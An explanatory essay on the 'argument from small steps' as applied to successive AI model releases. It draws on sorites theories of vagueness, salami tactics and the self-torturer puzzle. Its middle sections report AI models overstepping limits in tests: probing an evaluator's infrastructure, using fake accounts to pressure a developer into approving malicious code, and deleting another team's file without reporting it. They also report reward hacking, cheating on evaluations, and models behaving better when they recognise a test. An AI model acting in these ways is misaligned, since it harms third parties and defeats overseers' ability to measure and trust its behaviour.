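# The argument from small steps: sorites reasoning, salami tactics and thresholds for AI misbehaviour

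## What is the argument from small steps?

The argument from small steps is a form of reasoning about things that get worse a little at a time. Applied to artificial intelligence, the argument is that no release of an AI model is much worse than the last, so no release is the one to refuse. Ancient Greek philosophers knew this kind of reasoning as the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains ends up with a single grain. Military strategists and lawyers have met the same difficulty.

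An AI model, in this context, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and other data to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep improving their models and offering customers new versions, called releases. Developers usually give a new main number to a larger change, or new generation, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 belong to one generation and GPT-6 to the next. According to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), the average gap between Anthropic's major releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 days so far in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. At Anthropic's current pace, 20 releases would take about a year and a half.

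### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first model in the series is acceptable.
2. No model is more than slightly worse than the one before it.
3. A slight worsening never turns an acceptable model into an unacceptable one.
4. So every model in the series is acceptable.

"Worse" here refers to misbehaviour, which is anything an AI model does that its developers or users did not authorise and would object to, such as cheating on a task or leaving its test environment.

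Suppose a developer releases 20 successive models and tests them all on the same set of tasks. The first model takes an unauthorised action in 1% of the tasks, and the rate rises by one percentage point with each model, reaching 20% with the last. The developer decides that 1% is tolerable given how useful the first model is. It then accepts the second model because it is only one percentage point worse. By repeating this reasoning for each new model, the developer ends up approving one that takes unauthorised actions in one task out of five. The developer would probably have refused that model if it had come straight after the first.

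Philosophers call a row like this a sorites series, from the Greek word for a heap. It is an ordered row of cases, each barely different from its neighbour, in which a description is true of the first and false of the last. Premises 2 and 3 together imply what philosophers call the tolerance premise, the claim that if a description fits one case in the row, it also fits the next. The argument looks valid, so anyone who thinks that model 20 is unacceptable has to find something wrong with either a premise or a very ordinary kind of inference.

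The word "slightly" can mislead, because the size of a step depends on how it is measured. Each step in the example adds ten unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, but the step from model 1 to model 2 doubles the rate, while the step from model 19 to model 20 raises it by about a twentieth. A developer that judged steps by their proportional increase would worry most at the start of the series and least at the end, even though the later models behave worse.

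People reason this way about real models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about new AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's tests of how much its model Claude Mythos 5.2 could help with biological weapons. The model did modestly better than its predecessor. "The frog continues to boil," Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, alluding to the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heated water. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that this increment had crossed a dangerous threshold, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of the model that does. The example concerns ability rather than misbehaviour, but it likewise combines a sensible judgement about a single step with unease about where the steps lead.

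### What misbehaviour looks like

Most of the known examples come from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a set-up mistake. The model kept trying. It wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

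In a more serious case, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one episode it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

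Other cases are more mundane. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, with minimal effect on anyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of reward hacking, which is finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. An AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) was told to free up space in shared storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

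A single percentage like the one in the invented series combines all of this. Models can get worse by misbehaving more often or by doing more harm when they misbehave, and one can fall while the other rises. Anthropic called its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, meaning that its conduct came closest to what the company intends. Anthropic also thought that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Its failures were rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. Whether such a model is better or slightly worse than its predecessor depends on whether one measures how often it misbehaves or how much harm it does.

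### How developers report on a model and judge it

Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports the developer's tests and the model's risks. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the overall risk from all its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, whereas system cards accompany each release. The research organisation GovAI adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that risk reports go further than system cards because they also explain why the company decided to go ahead.

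A system card accompanies a single release, while a risk report covers the cumulative result of the releases so far. At one major release every 29 days, three to six releases can come out between risk reports. Anthropic undertakes to publish an interim discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report, but a series of small increments might not trigger that duty for some time.

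Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out how it will identify and handle the gravest risks from its models. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the February 2026 version, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic plans safeguards that include filters to block dangerous requests and precautions against theft of the model.

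A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help with weapons. The rate in the invented series measures a tendency, and it could climb from 1% to 20% without any change in that ability. Frameworks do consider tendencies to some extent. For AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough ability to carry out serious sabotage, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen, and evidence about a model's tendency to deceive can form part of that argument. This recommendation does not, however, set a limit on everyday misbehaviour.

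Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to what already exists. Model 12 in the series has a total risk of 12%, but its marginal risk over model 11 is one percentage point. Developers also compare their models with those of rivals. Anthropic's policy uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that its own systems matter less given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. The policy also commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Critics object to relying on marginal risk at all, since small additions can accumulate.

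A related distinction is between a relative test, which compares a new model with an earlier one or a competitor's, and an absolute threshold, which is a limit fixed without reference to either. Suppose the developer in the example adopts the rule that no model may be more than one point worse than its predecessor. All 19 later models pass. If the rule is that no model may exceed 10%, model 11 fails, however close it is to model 10. Actual documents often mix the two kinds of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, put the model's alignment risk at "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

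### Is each model only slightly worse?

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and logic doesn't guarantee it. A new model may behave better than the last one, or much worse.

The measurements so far show no steady climb. In July 2026, AISI published the rates at which three successive OpenAI models attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences may be noise, because each rate is based on about 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A test like this could not reliably detect a rise of one point, the size of each step in the invented series. AISI also treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor that looks for cheating can miss cases.

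Larger changes do show up in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which the security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs (report dated 12 November 2026), and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% (report dated 18 November 2026). These are different members of one family, so this is not quite a before-and-after comparison, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that models get slightly worse each time.

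Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether this is because of better training or because newer models recognise that they are in a test. If recognition explains much of the improvement, behaviour outside tests may have improved less than the scores did.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Capabilities have jumped before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap" in scores on many standard tests. Small changes in a model can also have large effects in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) felt that two models from November 2025 had improved only incrementally, yet in a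 way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems suddenly came within reach. He was describing a benefit, but a harmful ability could presumably arrive in the same way.

The puzzle arises only if misbehaviour increases gradually from one release to the next. If models improve, there is no worsening to excuse, and if one is suddenly much worse, that release is an obvious one to refuse. The argument is worth examining for the gradual case whether or not it is the actual one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents a different hypothesis, that many separate and smaller AI harms may accumulate and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

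### Three versions of the argument

People who appeal to small steps may have quite different things in mind, and the same row of 20 numbers fits all of them.

In the conceptual version, no line exists. Someone looks along the row for two neighbours, one acceptable and the other not, fails to find them, and concludes that no model could be the first unacceptable one. The problem is that the word "acceptable" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. More testing would not help, because this person already knows every rate exactly. Resolving this version requires an account of how vague words work and which premise fails when they generate a paradox, and theories of vagueness differ on that.

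In the practical version, each step is worth taking. A developer may be sure that 20% is unacceptable, and even have a definite limit in mind, yet find at every point that the benefit of the next release outweighs the harm of one more percentage point of misbehaviour. The developer then reaches a rate it would never have accepted at the outset. This is puzzling, because a series of good steps should add up to a good result. The explanation has to come from the theory of rational choice, which studies when to judge a single step and when to judge the whole plan, and how someone who has chosen a stopping point can keep to it.

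The strategic version involves a second party. Suppose a developer wants to reach model 20, and a regulator would block a jump from 1% to 20% but would not go to court over a single point. The developer can move one point at a time, and if the regulator starts to react to rises of one point, the developer can move by half a point. This is an example of salami tactics, which means taking something in pieces that are each too small to provoke the resistance that the whole would meet. Because the developer chooses the size of the steps with the regulator's response in mind, a better definition of "acceptable" is of limited use. The regulator needs to decide in advance what it will do when the pieces add up, and the developer needs to believe that the regulator will do it.

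A remedy for one version of the argument can fail against the others. Suppose a legislature declares that any rate of unauthorised actions above 10% is unacceptable. That settles the conceptual version for legal purposes, because there is now a clear line. But a developer at 10% may still find that model 11 is worth having and lobby for a limit of 11%. A developer trying to evade the rule can stay at 10% on the official test while arguing, case by case, about which actions count as unauthorised.

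## Does the heap paradox show that no model can be the first unacceptable one?

The best-known argument against drawing a line in a gradual series comes from Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, neither do two, and if two do not, neither do three. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), nobody knows why Eubulides devised the puzzle, but Greek Sceptics later used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

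The puzzle needs a sorites series, which is a finite series of cases ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies, as height does for "tall". The word must be true of the first case and false of the last, and the steps between cases must be small. The 20 invented AI models seem to qualify when ordered by their rate of unauthorised actions.

### Four forms of the paradox

The conditional form states every step: model 1 is acceptable; if model 1 is acceptable, so is model 2; if model 2 is acceptable, so is model 3; and so on up to model 20, with 19 conditionals in all. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

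The inductive form replaces the 19 conditionals with the tolerance premise, that if any model in the row is acceptable, so is the next. This makes the argument shorter and its weak point easier to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* recounts the logician George Boolos's observation that such a premise has absurd consequences as well as plausible ones. If a child is always still a child one day later, then a one-day-old child is still a child 36,500 days later, at the age of about 100. Likewise, the tolerance premise implies that if model 1 is acceptable, so is model 20, which hardly anyone would agree to if asked directly.

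The line-drawing form starts from the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. Model 1 is acceptable and some later model is not. Any non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so one of the unacceptable models has the lowest number. That model is the first unacceptable one, and the one before it is acceptable. Competent speakers therefore seem forced to draw a line that they also seem unable to draw.

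In the forced-march form, someone walks along the row and must give a verdict on each case. This form is the closest to a developer's position. After approving model 1, the developer finds no reason to reject model 2 or model 3, yet it must start rejecting models somewhere or it will approve model 20.

### The same reasoning in reverse

The paradox also runs backwards. Model 20 is unacceptable. A difference of one percentage point never turns an unacceptable model into an acceptable one, so model 19 is unacceptable too, and so is every model back to model 1. A developer that defends model 20 by small steps has no answer to a critic who uses small steps against model 1. If both arguments worked, every model in the row would be both acceptable and unacceptable, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong.

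Some people try to escape the paradox by refusing the first step. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* discusses slippery slope arguments of this kind, which forbid an early case because tolerance would lead from it to a terrible one. Asgeirsson objects that anyone who keeps tolerance and gives up the first case is committed to the view that nothing is permissible. Better slippery slope arguments rest on predictions, such as that a developer that approves model 2 will probably go on to approve model 3 because of competition or habit. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how companies behave, and the heap paradox doesn't support it.

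Most philosophers reject the tolerance premise. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, lists three questions this raises. If tolerance fails, must there be a sharp boundary? Why can't we say where tolerance fails, even when we know all the heights or grain counts? And why did the premise seem true? The main theories of vagueness differ in which of these questions they answer well.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we cannot find out where they are. Timothy Williamson, the view's leading modern defender, holds that there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. On this view, exactly one of the 19 conditionals about the models is false.

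*Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2021) gives the example of a hundred soldiers standing in order of height, from 6 feet 6 inches down to 5 feet 6, while someone judges by eye whether each is at least 5 feet 10. The judge will be confident about the soldiers at both ends and hesitant about those in the middle. There is still a first soldier shorter than 5 feet 10, so hesitation alone does not show that there is no boundary.

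Williamson explains our ignorance with a margin-for-error principle: if someone knows that a word applies to one case, it must also apply to cases that are barely different. Otherwise the person was right by luck. Suppose model 10 is the last acceptable model. Then nobody can know that it is acceptable, because model 11 is almost the same and is unacceptable. At best, they can know that model 9 is acceptable. The principle resembles tolerance, but it requires knowledge about the first case and establishes only truth about the next. If someone knows that model 9 is acceptable, then model 10 is acceptable, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows this, so the principle can't be applied again to reach model 11. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, mention that Williamson relies on this difference to deny that margins for error create a new paradox.

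The theory keeps ordinary logic intact, but it is hard to believe that people's loose use of "heap", or of "acceptable", selects one exact number. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of speakers' dispositions, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. The boundary, the pattern and the link between them are then all unknowable. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, raises a more technical difficulty. Ordinary margins for error concern what could easily have been otherwise, such as the size of a crowd. Whether 100 grains can make a heap could not have been otherwise, so Williamson has to appeal to slight changes in what the word might have meant. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles do not govern all inexact knowledge.

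Under epistemicism, a developer can treat vagueness as ordinary risk. Each step has a small chance of crossing the line, and the developer can't consistently round every chance down to zero, because one of the steps must cross it. If all 19 steps are equally likely to do so, each has a chance of about 5%. By model 11, the developer has taken ten steps, so the chance of having crossed the line is ten in 19, or about 53%, even though no step looked dangerous.

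### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationists think that our use of a vague word leaves several boundaries open rather than fixing a single hidden one. They consider every reasonable way of making the word precise. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose that any whole-number limit from 5% to 15% would be a reasonable way to make "acceptable" precise. With any of these limits, models 1 to 5 are acceptable and models 16 to 20 are unacceptable. Models 6 to 15 are borderline. There is a first unacceptable model whichever limit we choose, so it is true that there is one. But which model it is depends on the limit, so we cannot truly say of any particular model that it is the first. The tolerance premise is false, although none of the 19 conditionals is false by itself.

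The supervaluationist answer is neat, but it strains the ordinary meaning of "there is". If there is a first unacceptable model, it surely has to be one of the 20. Graff complains that supervaluationists take some of our intuitions about truth seriously while giving less weight to the intuition that "which one?" has an answer. Their answer also faces what philosophers call the problem of higher-order vagueness. A sharp line between clearly acceptable and borderline models seems no easier to believe in than one between acceptable and unacceptable models.

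Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, nevertheless defends supervaluationism as practical advice to check, before relying on a vague premise, whether it is true however one makes it precise. "A model one point worse than an acceptable model is acceptable" fails this check, but "A model that misbehaves less than an acceptable model, and is otherwise the same, is acceptable" passes. Keefe also allows people to stipulate that a borderline case counts. A developer that decides to treat model 8 as acceptable is then committed to accepting models 1 to 7, but not model 9.

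### Degrees of acceptability

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. On this view, the sentence "model n is acceptable" might be true to degree 1 − 0.05n. It would be true to degree 1 for a model that never misbehaved, 0.95 for model 1, 0.5 for model 10 and 0 for model 20.

We can score the conditionals with a system that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* sets out. If A is true to degree a and B to degree b, "if A then B" is true to degree 1 − a + b, with a maximum of 1. So when B is less true than A, the conditional falls short of 1 by the difference. Acceptability falls by 0.05 at each step, so all 19 conditionals are true to degree 0.95, which would explain why each one is so easy to accept.

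We use strong conjunction to combine the premises and calculate how far they support the conclusion. If two statements have degrees of truth a and b, their strong conjunction has degree a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. The first premise and the first conditional give 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, and each further conditional subtracts another 0.05. The conclusion's degree of truth cannot be lower than the result.

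| Model reached | Conditionals used | Guaranteed degree of acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 |

All 20 premises are nearly true, and together they guarantee nothing about model 20. (If model 1 scored a perfect 1, the guarantee would end at 0.05, which is not much better.)

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington found the same pattern in reasoning under uncertainty. Keefe explains it through the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every sentence in their book but writes in the preface that it surely contains a mistake. This is reasonable because small doubts accumulate. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. Ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each can therefore lead to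 a conclusion with a probability of zero. Edgington gives vague statements a "verity", or closeness to clear truth, and verities obey the same rule.

Adams's result matters even to developers with no interest in vagueness. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that model 1 is acceptable and 95% sure, at each later release, that the latest change has not made an acceptable model unacceptable. By model 20, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is about 36% if the possible errors are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. A developer that keeps judging each new model safe because the last one was has less reason for confidence at every step, unless it sometimes assesses a model from scratch.

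As a theory of vagueness, the approach has problems. It is unclear what would make 0.85 the right score for model 3 rather than 0.84. Mark Sainsbury, a critic of many-valued logic, said of its many sharp lines that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Keefe's main objection concerns the general tolerance premise. People accept it because they think so small a difference cannot matter, not because they have checked 19 conditionals and added them up. But Edgington's theory gives the general premise a verity of zero, so its appeal cannot come from being nearly true. Other degree theories do make it nearly true, but they then allow a very short argument to lead from nearly true premises to a false conclusion.

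### Contextualism and incoherence

Contextualists say the argument goes wrong because the standard changes partway through. In Raffman and Hyde's example, speakers will call someone aged exactly 65 "old" when comparing that age with 65 years and a day, but "middle-aged" when comparing it with an age one day younger. They give both ages in each pair the same verdict, so their verdict on 65 changes from one pair to the other. The members of every pair may deserve the same verdict when we consider them together, but the paradox needs one standard for the whole series, and no single standard makes tolerance true throughout.

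Graff adds that standards depend on people's interests. One grain of coffee makes no difference to someone who wants a drink, but it can matter a great deal to someone using the coffee to tip a finely balanced scale. When we consider two very similar things together, distinguishing them usually takes more effort than it is worth, so we treat them as the same. As a result, the boundary is never between the two things we are considering.

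Critics reply that this explains how people behave on a forced march but does not solve the original paradox, because the series of rates from 1% to 20% exists whether or not anyone steps through it. Still, contextualism contains the most direct warning for a release committee. If the committee only compares neighbouring models, it can expect to find no difference that matters, wherever the line is. It would do better to write down what the models are for and how much misbehaviour is acceptable for that purpose, then judge every model by that standard.

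A more radical response is to accept that the paradox has no solution. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that some vague words, such as words for colours, follow incoherent rules. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued that words like "heap" apply to nothing. If "acceptable" and "unacceptable" also apply to nothing, then no model is either one, not even the first, and the view gives no reason to release a model or to refuse one. It also leaves unexplained how people use such words successfully all the time. At most, it gives a developer a reason to replace the word "acceptable" with a number.

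### Do AI releases form a sorites series?

AI releases do not fit the paradox very well. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, show that sorites arguments have more premises than people tend to notice. They require a measurable order, a unit small enough to ignore, and a separate factual premise for each pair of neighbours that the gap between them is no larger than that unit. In one of their examples, the first man in a row is 1.2 metres tall and each of the others is a millimetre taller than the man in front, so after a thousand steps the man is 2.2 metres tall.

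The 20 models cover their range in only 19 steps. If the row of men covered its range in 19 steps, each man would be over five centimetres taller than the last. Few people would insist that a man five centimetres taller than a short man must also be short. A difference of one percentage point also matters, since it means 10,000 more unauthorised actions over a million tasks. Real releases may differ by more than that, in which case the premise that the gap is small is false, regardless of how we treat vagueness.

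A defender of the argument could fill the gaps with imaginary models at 1.01%, 1.02% and so on. Tolerance would then become tempting again, and the word "acceptable" would be puzzling. But the developer only has to judge the 20 real models, not the 1,881 imaginary ones, and the differences between the real models are large enough to argue about.

The order of the models is also questionable, since a model can misbehave less often and still do more harm. A model that saves files in the wrong folder in 12% of tasks is probably better than one that misbehaves in only 11% but sometimes sends private data to strangers. Even with "red", we may be unable to say which of two patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness. A developer could combine frequency, severity and stakes into one score, such as expected harm, but people will disagree about the weights, and a step that is small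 under one weighting may be large under another. The stakes can also change abruptly while the rate rises slowly. A rate that is tolerable in a program for sorting holiday photos may be intolerable once the same program handles hospital records.

In the heap paradox, everyone knows how many grains there are, but some of the doubt about whether an AI model is acceptable comes from ignorance. *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could. For example, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. Further test runs would likewise reduce the margin of error in the cheating rates AISI measured. A developer that describes a model as a borderline case may not have tested it enough.

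Sometimes there is no paradox, because the line depends on cause and effect. Graff points out that people readily accept that some straw breaks the camel's back, although they can't say which. If "acceptable" meant that a model would not bring down a customer's network, nobody would find it obvious that one more unauthorised action could never make the difference.

### Where the line is, and who has to find it

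The paradox cannot show that no model is the first unacceptable one. If model 1 is acceptable and model 20 is not, ordinary logic implies that there is a first unacceptable model, and both epistemicists and supervaluationists accept this. Degree theorists can avoid a single sharp line, but only by saying that acceptability declines gradually along the series, which doesn't help anyone who wants to release model 20. The paradox gives much better grounds for doubting that we could find the line by comparing the models one pair at a time. It is therefore unfair to demand that someone who thinks the series goes too far identify exactly which model crosses the line.

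A developer still has to act in the borderline zone, where philosophers disagree about what to do. In a moral example from *Vague Value*, it seems permissible to save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and thirteen is a borderline case. Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, recommends maximising expected moral value, but adds that its practical implications depend on which theory of vagueness is true. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, thinks that rational people have to choose arbitrarily, and that their choice then limits what they may choose later. On this account, a developer needs no special reason to stop at model 10 rather than model 9 or 11, but it cannot make a new arbitrary choice each time a model is ready.

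Which models a developer may release also depends on who has to prove what. Someone who calls a ferry a borderline case of "seaworthy" admits that they do not know it is seaworthy. With reasonable limits running from 5% to 15%, a developer that must know a model is acceptable before releasing it has to stop at model 5. If critics must instead show that a model is unacceptable, the developer can go on to model 15.

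## Can every step be worth taking when the whole sequence is not?

A developer might know exactly which models are unacceptable and still end up releasing one, because each release looked worthwhile at the time. Philosophers usually discuss this problem through a thought experiment about a man who tortures himself for money.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he can leave it there or turn it up by one. Each turn earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back down. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, but he does between distant ones, and the highest are excruciating.

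Every week, another turn seems to do him no harm and earns him $10,000. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in permanent agony. He would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. The self-torturer's preferences form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000, so no ranking of the settings from best to worst fits his preferences. Loops like this can also lose people money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each exchange. After three exchanges, he has his original computer and three dollars less.

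The case is puzzling because the self-torturer seems quite normal. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse a life of agony at any price. Quinn concluded that the standard theory needs revising.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, add a variant in which the wearer has amnesia. Each week he has forgotten the earlier turns, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He seems reasonable even if he reaches setting 1,000. The original self-torturer doesn't have this excuse, because he knows about the whole series. A release committee that considers only the current model chooses to reason like the man with amnesia.

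### Differences too small to feel

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. As Tenenbaum and Raffman recount the argument, neighbouring settings can't really be indistinguishable. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". Because he describes the first and last settings differently, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. He should treat those changes as evidence that the pain is rising, and at some point another $10,000 will no longer make up for the added pain.

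We also have a logical reason to expect hidden differences. Suppose the wearer can't tell setting 1 from 2, or 2 from 3, but can tell 1 from 3. Then he can distinguish 1 from 2 indirectly, by comparing each with 3. If indirect comparisons like this never worked, every setting up to the top of the dial would have to feel the same as setting 1.

Testers can detect small differences between AI models in the same way, but they need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the cheating rate from 12% to 13%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 17,000 runs of each model. AISI used about 475. After ten such rises, from 12% to 22%, a little over 200 runs each of the first and last models would be enough.

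Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the frequencies matter to the self-torturer, who may care only about how he feels now and not about the words he would use on other occasions. That doubt is reasonable for pain, which is bad because of how it feels, but much weaker for misbehaviour. If a model deletes a customer's file without permission, the file is gone whether or not any test can detect that deletions have become slightly more common.

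### Where marginal reasoning stops

Suppose each step in a series brings 1 unit of benefit and the total harm after n steps is 0.05n². The net gain is then n − 0.05n². Step n adds 0.1n − 0.05 units of harm, so each step adds more harm than the one before.

| Step | Harm added by this step | Total benefit | Total harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
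| 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 1.05 | 11 | 6.05 | 4.95 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.95 | 30 | 45 | −15 |

Someone who compares each step's added benefit with its added harm takes step 10, because the harm of 0.95 is less than the benefit of 1, and refuses step 11, because the harm rises to 1.05. That person stops at the best possible place without looking at the totals. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution. Some pollution is worth allowing because of what it lets people produce, until one more unit would do more harm than good.

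This holds for any series in which one scale can measure both the gains and the harms. The net gain of the series is the sum of the net gains of its steps, so if every step is a gain, the series is too. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer might want to return all the money before he reaches the point where another turn stops being worthwhile. That cannot happen on a single scale, because his running total can't fall below zero without at least one losing turn. In the table, the losing steps begin at 11, well before the total returns to zero at 20.

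So if a whole series does more harm than good, some of its steps must too. People may take those steps anyway because they round small harms down to zero. Suppose a developer's tests miss any added harm below 3. Step 11 appears to bring a benefit of 1 and no harm, and so does every later step up to step 30, which adds 2.95. The tests first detect a problem at step 31, which would add 3.05, so the developer stops at step 30 with a net loss of 15. The developer could have prevented this by using the same tests to compare each step with the starting point. The total harm at step 8 is 3.2, which the tests can detect, and the developer could then follow the total and stop at step 10.

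A developer may also measure the harm perfectly but bear only part of it. If it bears a fifth and the public bears the rest, the developer's share of the harm from step 50 is 0.99, so the step is still worth taking for the developer. By then the developer is 25 units better off and the public is 100 units worse off. The whole sequence is worth taking for the developer but not for everyone together, so there is no paradox.

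Steps that cannot be undone make these mistakes permanent. If the developer that went to step 30 could return to step 10, it would turn a loss of 15 into a gain of 5. Unlike the self-torturer, AI developers can sometimes go back. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't recall one whose files other people have downloaded.

### Is it only the heap again?

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the standard theory fails because it cannot accommodate what they call vague projects, which people carry out through many small actions, none of which is essential. When someone is writing a book, for example, no particular minute of typing is necessary, and reading another newspaper article may be more pleasant. But someone who always reads the next article will never write the book. On their account, the project requires the writer to do enough typing overall, and it permits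 typing at a given moment even when something else would be better then, so a pattern of actions can be irrational even though no single action in it is.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, living relatively free of pain and making a decent amount of money. The first permits him to refuse an offer, but he can't refuse every offer and still carry out the second. He is rational if he stops anywhere that serves both projects acceptably, and rationality doesn't require a more precise stopping point.

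This view fits many people's intuitions about one-off offers. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer ought to stop. Trustworthy scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, although the self-torturer should refuse the same trade. The standard theory has trouble treating the two cases differently, because the pain and the money are the same in both.

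Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the self-torturer puzzle is the heap paradox in practical form. The claim that every turn of the dial is worth taking relies on a tolerance premise: if one setting is not the best place to stop, the next one isn't either. Like other tolerance premises, it is false on most theories of vagueness, though tempting. Early turns are clearly worth the money, late ones clearly are not, and there is a zone between them where it is unclear. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that zone.

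Tenenbaum and Raffman had considered and rejected the comparison with the heap. They said the self-torturer is deciding whether each small increase in pain is worth the money, not searching for the last bearable pain. Elson accepts that description but points out that "worth the money" is also vague, so it can produce a heap paradox just as "bearable" can. This seems right, at least for harms that people can feel or measure. Elson admits that the argument does not solve the case of truly imperceptible pain.

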